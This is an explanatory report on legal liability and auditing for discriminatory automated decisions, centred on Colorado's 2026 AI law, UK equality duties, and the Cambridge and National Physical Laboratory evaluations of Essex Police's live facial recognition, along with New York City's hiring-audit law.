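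Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and focuses on information. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services.

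Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to tell deployers an AI system's purpose, its known limitations and how staff should review its output. Developers must also announce updates that are likely to affect results, including changes to default settings. Deployers must tell people that they use the system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role and how to ask for a human review.

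The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the system, and must look at the underlying evidence and not simply "default to the system output". This defines oversight much better than a bare requirement for a human decision does. But deployers have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may excuse those that reject the most applicants.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains. People can still sue under the state's older discrimination laws. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that in these cases, under the new law, the developer and deployer each pay according to their relative fault, and the developer pays nothing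 if the deployer used the system for an unintended purpose. Neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination.

That last provision protects small deployers from developers' one-sided contracts. But the law adds no new joint liability, so a victim may still be unable to collect a bankrupt company's share of the damages.

### The British police force that did not ask

In Britain, public bodies cannot leave the question of bias to their suppliers. The Equality Act 2010 requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, a rule known as the public sector equality duty. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its live facial recognition cameras, which had probably scanned his face in Cardiff, and won in the Court of Appeal in 2020.

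The developer had refused to describe the faces it used to train the software, because it considered them a trade secret. The judges found this understandable, but held that the force still had to meet its own duty, which it could not delegate. The force should have taken reasonable steps to find out, either directly or through independent testing, whether the software was biased by race or sex. Having officers check every match was not enough to meet that duty. The court also found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to place the cameras.

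Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. This makes the duty much easier to enforce than a ban on disparate impact, for which a claimant needs the data that the force had failed to collect. The duty's weakness is that it covers only how a public body reaches its decision. A force that tests its software, finds a disparity and seriously considers it may be able to keep using it. Police chiefs reversed the higher threshold for the national database in 2024, and whether they met the duty would depend on how carefully they weighed the effect on women and ethnic minorities.

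The British government now wants a dedicated law for police and other public bodies that use face recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, proposes specific powers and obligations for them. A new independent body would replace several existing watchdogs, with the power to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government also plans to keep the rules for police and private companies consistent. These are high-level proposals, so the Equality Act, human rights law and data protection law still govern police cameras.

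### One lowered threshold

Suppose a hospital buys software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to quit within a year. The developer recommends rejecting anyone above 80. At that setting, the software rejects 10% of white applicants and 12% of Black applicants. The hospital has too many applicants to interview, so it lowers the threshold to 60. The software now rejects 30% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, including a Black nurse who would have stayed for years.

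The share of Black applicants who pass was 98% of the white share (88% against 90%) and is now 71% (50% against 70%), below the American benchmark of four fifths. The developer's tests at 80 would have shown nothing wrong. The nurse's options depend on where the hospital is:

| Law | Hospital | Developer | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Faces a fine if it ignored the instructions or failed to monitor | Faces a fine if it failed to test or give adequate instructions | Regulator proves the breach |
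| EU and British equality law | Liable unless it can justify the threshold | Usually not liable | Nurse shows that the threshold puts Black applicants at a disadvantage; hospital justifies it |
| US federal employment law | Liable unless the threshold is necessary for the job | Possibly liable as the hospital's agent | Nurse proves the disparity and its cause; hospital proves necessity; nurse can still win by showing a fairer alternative |
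| Colorado discrimination law, with the 2026 rules on fault | Pays its share | Pays its share, but only if the hospital used the software as intended | Nurse proves discrimination; court divides the fault |

The hospital is the main defendant everywhere. In the United States, the nurse can cite the developer's recommended setting as the fairer alternative. The hospital might answer that a threshold of 80 would mean more interviews than it can hold, and the court would have to decide whether that is a good enough reason. In Britain, a public hospital would also have breached the equality duty if it changed the setting without considering the effect on Black applicants.

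The developer's legal position in the United States depends on how the software works. If it rejects applicants automatically, the nurse can argue, as Mobley did, that the hospital delegated the decision to the developer. If it only passes a score to a recruiter, the developer can argue, as CoreLogic did, that the hospital chose the setting and made the decision. In Colorado, the developer and the hospital would probably argue about whether a threshold of 60 was an "intended" use, so who pays could depend on the wording of the manual.

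In several situations, nobody would answer for the harm. If a court accepts the hospital's justification, the disparity is lawful, even though the software was wrong about this nurse. A white nurse whom the software wrongly rejected would have no discrimination claim. If the law treats the threshold as the hospital's decision alone and the hospital goes bankrupt, a Black nurse could win the case and collect nothing. If a private hospital in the EU uses a model that was on sale before December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply.

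The nurse may also never learn why she was rejected. Colorado's statute entitles her to the name of the software, its version and developer, and the kinds of data it used, but does not list the threshold. She cannot see how other applicants fared. The developer's tests may be confidential, and would have covered the wrong setting. Campaign groups can afford to investigate such patterns, but the appeals court in the CoreLogic case ruled that the housing charity could not sue, because spending money to oppose a company's product does not count as an injury. A law that makes employers publish test results, as New York City's law on hiring audits does, could give her some initial evidence.

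Shoppers in Colorado have less protection than the nurse because the state's new law does not list shop security among the decisions it covers. A store could therefore lower the threshold on its face recognition cameras without having to tell anyone or offer a review. A shopper whom staff wrongly threw out could try to sue under older laws or hope that the FTC would act, as it did against Rite Aid after the company had used the technology for eight years.

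## What can an audit of a system in use reveal?

A deployment audit can show how other applicants fared, which the rejected nurse could not see. Auditors examine a system's records of many people, its settings, and what staff did with its output. Testing a model in a laboratory is simpler because the testers already know the right answers and only have to count the mistakes.

Near-perfect test scores do not show how well face recognition works in the real world, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*. Written evidence to the UK Parliament adds that the tests use unrealistically good pictures and leave out the people who check the matches. An audit of a system in use can include these people and the pictures the system actually receives, but auditors often don't know the correct results to compare with the system's output. If a wanted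 man walks past a police camera without setting off an alert, the police never learn that the system missed him.

### The records an auditor needs

Each step between a model's score and a harm needs its own record:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Settings, software version and the date of each change | Which threshold and which model produced this error? |
| People exposed, by group | How likely was an innocent person in each group to set off an alert? |
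| Alerts, with scores and photographs | Did the error come from a borderline score or a bad photograph? |
| Staff decisions, with reasons | Do staff dismiss false alerts equally often for each group? |
| Outcomes | Did the system pick the right person, and what happened to them? |
| Corrections | How long did the mistake last, and did anyone put it right? |

Few deployers keep all of these, and even the count of people exposed can be unreliable. Essex Police, in England, has used live facial recognition since August 2024. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, gives 2,586,230 faces scanned and four false alerts over 76 deployments. The force's website gives the same number of deployments and false alerts but only "more than 108,000 faces". The false alert rate is about 1 in 647,000 by the first count and 1 in 27,000 by the second. The smaller count must be far too low, since a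 single deployment in October 2024 scanned 39,401 faces.

Neither total is broken down by ethnicity. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* says the force does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists either, because it selects people using crime data and intelligence rather than personal characteristics. But a watchlist can be unbalanced however the people on it are chosen, and its make-up affects who is falsely matched.

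Auditors can estimate ethnicity from names or by looking at people, as the researchers who studied American tax audits did with names and neighbourhoods. Mistakes in these estimates usually make a disparity look smaller. If two groups are the same size and observers put a share *e* of each into the wrong one, then

> measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap.

With 15% of people in the wrong group, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7.

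Missing outcomes are harder to make up for, because deployers usually learn the truth only about people they acted on. Suppose a welfare office investigates 1,000 of its 20,000 recipients and finds that 400 broke the rules. The office caught about 30% of all rule-breakers if 5% of the other 19,000 recipients also broke the rules, but only about 7% if 30% of them did. It can estimate the actual rate by investigating a random sample of the people its model did not select, but that puts more honest people through an investigation.

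Even the outcome of an alert can be uncertain. In 16 deployments that Essex Police listed on its website in June 2026, the cameras raised 145 alerts, and the force counted every one as correct. But it recorded only 118 "positive interventions", so in up to 27 cases it may have judged the match from the pictures alone. For one deployment, it recorded an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert. Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, or someone may have filled in the form wrongly. If the force had kept the pictures, an auditor could ask independent examiners to compare the faces in a sample of alerts.

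### Two tests of the same cameras

Yeung and Li's *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* describes testing in real settings as an important opportunity to collect evidence. Police can check whether a facial recognition system's matches are correct, without stopping anyone, by sending people whose identities they know past the cameras. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge ran this kind of test for Essex Police in February 2025, six months after the force began using its cameras. They published the results in March 2026 as *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*.

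The force had little evidence about its own software before then. Its earlier equality assessment relied on tests of different algorithms, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The assessment also repeated a claim by the developer, the Israeli company Corsight, that its software had the least bias of any NIST had tested. NIST had no information to support the figures behind this claim.

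In the Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in normal use. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) instead ran the software on video from 2022 of 401 volunteers, who had each walked past police cameras about ten times.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
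|---|---|---|
| Setting | Live cameras in Chelmsford | Recordings from London and Cardiff |
| True positive rate at a threshold of 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Rate for Black people compared with white people | About 10 points higher | 3.2 points higher |
| Statistically significant difference? | Yes | No |

The Cambridge true positive rate comes from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, and the ethnic difference from Jennings's summary.

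This difference can be a problem even though a correct match is not an error. If 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist walk past, police will catch about ten more of the Black people, even if all 200 are wanted for the same offence. Bland told the journalists Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that this "warrants further investigation". When police are looking for missing children, white children are at a disadvantage because the system is more likely to overlook them.

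### Why both results can be right

Both tests found a difference in the same direction, and the laboratory test did not show that the difference is zero. Its estimate of 3.2 points has a standard error of about 2.1, so the data are compatible with anything from a 1-point advantage for white people to a 7-point advantage for Black people. The Cambridge estimate of 10 points is outside that range, but it comes from fewer people and is probably less precise.

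The tests may even have measured the same bias. Suppose the scores for correct matches follow a bell curve in each group, and the curve for Black people is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. If the system finds half the people on the watchlist, the groups' detection rates differ by 10 percentage points. If clearer views of faces raise all the scores until the system finds 89%, the gap falls to just under 5 points, because both rates are close to the maximum. About four times in ten, a test as precise as the laboratory's would not find a gap of that size statistically significant.

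The volunteers in the laboratory's recordings gave the cameras a better view than many passers-by would. The organisers told them to walk through the right area and not to look down at their phones, and took their watchlist photographs the same day. Essex Police has some evidence that its cameras find a smaller share of people than the laboratory's tests did. After a false alert in October 2024, the force reran the day's footage at a lower threshold of 40. The live system had correctly picked out four people, and the rerun added four more who also appeared to be on the watchlist. If all eight were on it, the live system had found half of them, which is close to the Cambridge result. Eight people is a very small sample, though, and nobody confirmed who the extra four were.

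Place and weather also affect accuracy. The laboratory found that the true positive rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another day at Piccadilly Circus, a significant difference. More Black volunteers took part on the Piccadilly day, so conditions there may explain some of their advantage. A stronger design would send equal numbers from each group past every camera on every day.

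Whether a difference is statistically significant also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 40, the laboratory found the same 3.2-point gap between Black and white volunteers, but the variation between ethnic groups was now significant. The system recognised nearly everyone at this lower threshold, so results varied less from person to person and the same gap stood out more clearly, even though the software was no less fair.

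The choice of statistical test can also matter. At 55, the software recognised Black men 94.3% of the time and white men 86.5%. The laboratory compared all six groups of ethnicity and sex together and found that chance would produce differences as large as these 15% of the time. Comparing only Black men with white men, using the laboratory's standard errors, gives a figure of about 0.2%. This overstates the evidence, because these are the highest and lowest of six groups, which can form 15 pairs. Multiplying by 15 to allow for this gives about 4%, just inside the usual 5% limit. The laboratory's test gives a weaker result partly because such tests normally assume that people's results vary equally in every group, whereas Black men's varied much less than the others'. Both calculations are valid, but a force that reads only "not statistically significant" would not learn that another reasonable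 test puts the difference just inside the limit.

### What six false matches can show

False matches matter more to the public, since they can lead police to stop someone who is not on the watchlist. Six occurred in the Cambridge study, and four of them involved Black people, who made up 23.8% of the observations. If every observation had carried the same risk, the chance of four or more would be

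> 15 × 0.238⁴ × 0.762² + 6 × 0.238⁵ × 0.762 + 0.238⁶ ≈ 0.032,

or about 3%. Wilding and Booth quote the study's own conclusion that the pattern was "unlikely to be due to chance alone".

This calculation treats each walk past the camera as an independent trial, which is doubtful when the same actors walk past repeatedly. Someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist may set off a false alert every time. If the four false matches of Black people came from two actors, and the other two matches from two different people, then two of the four people misidentified were Black, which would happen by chance about 24% of the time. Wilding and Booth, however, describe six misidentified *people*. If these were six different people, the chance is still about 4%, given that one in four people in the sample was Black.

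The laboratory's results show how strongly false alerts can cluster:

| Threshold | False alerts | People who set them off | Rate, Black women | Rate, white women | Significant variation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 5.0% | 0% | Yes |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 2.7% | 0% | Yes |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.8% | 0% | No |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.3% | 0% | No |

At a threshold of 55, the rates imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts, in about ten walks. Her risk was about 50% per walk, while the other 59 Black women had no false alerts, so the average rate of 0.8% for Black women describes neither her risk nor theirs. If she shops where police regularly use the cameras, they may stop her repeatedly. An audit should therefore count the people affected as well as the alerts.

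At high thresholds, false alerts become too rare to compare between groups. The laboratory acknowledges that seven alerts are too few to reveal any variation. Essex Police, however, says that neither study found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively" misidentifies people. For the Cambridge study, that claim is hard to reconcile with the passage that Wilding and Booth quote. The claim is accurate for the laboratory's study at a threshold of 55, but it omits the large disparities just below that threshold.

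These rates come from a watchlist of 180,000 people, far longer than any that police have used on the street. The laboratory chose that length to produce enough errors to study, then divided the rates by 10 or 100 to estimate them for shorter lists. At a threshold of 50, it estimates that 1 in 375 Black women would set off a false alert with 18,000 people on the list, and about 1 in 3,700 with 1,800. It considers the system unfair in the first case and fair in the second.

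The ratio between the groups is the same in both cases, but the verdict changes because the laboratory accepts a disparity if its effect on people is negligible. It cites police guidance that false alerts should be rarer than 1 in 1,000. Whether an effect is negligible is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and the size of the crowd affects it. At 1 in 1,000, scanning the 2.59 million faces that Essex scanned would have produced about 2,600 false alerts.

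### How Essex kept its threshold

Essex Police paused its use of the cameras on 26 August 2025. Jennings's assessment links the pause to three false alerts in the previous nine days, but also lists it among the responses to the Cambridge study. The force gives the study as its reason. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the data protection regulator published an audit that mentioned it.

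The false alerts revealed, as neither test had, how high a false match could score. In the laboratory, none scored above 61, but on 26 August the software wrongly matched a passer-by to a missing child with a score of 75.46. The child's photograph was large enough but showed the face from the side. Another false match, on 23 August, scored 55.19 against a photograph of "reasonable quality". The force's website nevertheless attributes all four of its false alerts to poor photographs. A side view may count as a poor photograph, but a check on image size would not reject it.

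During the pause, Corsight adjusted the software, and the force began to reject watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. These corrections are useful, but because of them the two studies may not describe the system now in use. An auditor would have to repeat the tests on the current version to find out whether the changes reduced the disparity, as Corsight says they did.

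The researchers disagreed about the threshold. The Cambridge team suggested lowering it below 55. The laboratory considered 55 fair with the two shorter watchlists, and 50 fair only with the shortest. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the county's committee advised Essex Police not to ignore either study, and to bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed. The force says it favoured neither study. It kept the threshold at 55, where it had been since the first deployment.

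Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, had recommended against going above 55, because the cameras would miss more dangerous offenders. Going down to 51 would find 1.7% more of the people on the watchlist but raise the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%. Taylor thought the gain was not necessarily worth it. The 0.23% increase fits the laboratory's results for a list of 180,000 people. Essex's lists have about 2,000, so the increase there should be about 90 times smaller.

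The 16 deployments that the force listed in June 2026 scanned about 281,000 faces. At the laboratory's error rates, a threshold of 51 would have added about seven false alerts and between three and five correct ones, which makes Taylor's caution seem reasonable. But the laboratory's rate for a short watchlist, 1 in 57,000, implies about 45 false alerts among the 2.59 million faces scanned before the pause, and the force recorded four. If the true rate is as low as the force's records suggest, a threshold of 51 would have added less than one false alert to the 16 deployments, and the Cambridge suggestion looks better.

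The difference between 45 and four has several possible explanations. The laboratory's estimate depends on only three people. Its volunteers and watchlist also included far larger shares of Black and Asian people than an Essex shopping street probably does, and white volunteers set off no false alerts at 55. The force may also have counted some false alerts as correct. The best threshold depends partly on which explanation is right, and finding out would require an independent check of past alerts.

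The force started using the cameras again in April 2026. Corsight has since announced that the cameras scanned 353,000 faces and led to 57 arrests with no false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the rate recorded before the pause, there was about a 58% chance of no false matches in that many faces, so the result does not show that the system has improved.

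Essex Police will now review alerts, interventions and outcomes by age, gender and ethnicity every quarter. With about four false alerts a year, most of these reviews will cover one or none. Because correct alerts are far more common, the reviews could reveal differences in how officers treat people after a correct alert much sooner than differences in who is falsely flagged.

### What other audits measured

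The ICO, the data protection regulator, made 107 recommendations in its audits of five British police forces, 29 of them to the Metropolitan Police. The audits show whether a force has the right policies, training and records, which outsiders cannot easily check. In Essex, the ICO found a "reasonable" level of assurance for live cameras and a "high" level for searches of stored photographs. These ratings measure compliance with data protection law, not how often the software is wrong about each group, so a force could earn a good rating with a biased algorithm if it had identified the risk and documented its response.

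The number of recommendations does not measure harm, because a missing training record and an untested algorithm each count as one. The recommendation most relevant to unequal errors was the ICO's advice to all forces to test routinely for bias and discriminatory outcomes, whether they come from the software, its training data or the watchlist.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had much better data when it examined its own model for spotting fraud in requests for advance benefit payments, because it knew which claims the model had flagged and what its staff had decided. Its fairness analysis of February 2024 found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", as Booth reported in *The Guardian* that December. The model wrongly flagged some groups more than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

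The department had not analysed race, sex, religion or pregnancy. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained its analysis through a freedom of information request, but the released version omits which ages or nationalities fared worse. Officials feared that fraudsters could use those details. That risk might justify withholding how the model scores a claim, but it is a weaker reason for withholding which groups the model wrongly flags. The department said the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination because a person makes the final decision. To support that, it would have to compare how often staff clear wrongly flagged people in each group.

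Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that lets employers use automated tools to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate in that comparison. The law does not cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool after publishing a very poor result.

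If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. In the earlier example of ten applicants, the median is 70. Two of the five people in group A score above it, compared with three of the five in group B, so the auditor would report that group A is at a disadvantage. But an employer that interviews only the top two would interview nobody from group B. An auditor can therefore follow the city's rules and still report the wrong group as disadvantaged.

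Few employers publish an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that gets a bad result therefore has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool. As a result, the published audits may show less bias than there is in the tools employers use.

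The New York City agency that enforces Local Law 144 mostly waited for complaints, and received two in two years. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that three quarters of test calls about the law to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Most rejected candidates would not know enough to complain, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

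### Who commissions the audit, and who acts on it

Most of these audits depend on the organisation being audited. The officer who authorises Essex Police's deployments, Jennings, also wrote its equality assessment. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, a national police body commissioned the laboratory's test in collaboration with Taylor's office, and Taylor later advised the force on what the results meant. New York employers choose and pay their own auditors.

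This does not make the findings wrong. The Cambridge team reported results that were unwelcome to the force that commissioned it, and the laboratory published enough detail for others to question its conclusions. The danger is greater when the client can decide whether anyone sees the results. Workday, for example, kept its bias tests from the people suing it. An agreement to publish, signed before the work starts, would remove much of that danger.

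Access limits what an auditor can find. The laboratory tested the software but not the officers who check its alerts. In *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), people who work on New York's audits describe how hard it is to get data from employers and developers. Campaigners usually must rely on freedom of information requests, which in Britain apply only to public bodies. Even so, Big Brother Watch says it warned about Essex's cameras almost a year before the pause became public.

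Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray had some of the best access. They attended six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition, where they could watch officers respond to alerts, and they could also read the force's documents. In *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), they thank the force for its willingness to take part in the research. They could confirm that only 8 of 42 matches were correct. Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* reports that they called for the trials to stop until the force had dealt with their concerns, including the unclear legal basis for the cameras. The force criticized the findings and began using the cameras regularly the following year. Fussey is now due to review the fairness of Essex's cameras, on a date yet to be agreed.

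An audit can have more effect when someone has the power to act on it or the deployer already wants to. Essex Police paused its cameras and improved its checks on photographs, though it kept the same threshold. Police chiefs ordered a higher threshold for custody photograph searches after tests showed bias, then dropped the change within a month. Bot Mutiny reports that the police inspectorate still found the bias in those searches in November 2026.

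A deployer could commit in advance to how it will respond to an audit's results. Before the Cambridge study began, Essex Police could have announced how large a gap between groups would lead it to change the threshold, and what it would do if the two studies disagreed. It could still have chosen 55, but the public could have checked whether that choice followed from the evidence.
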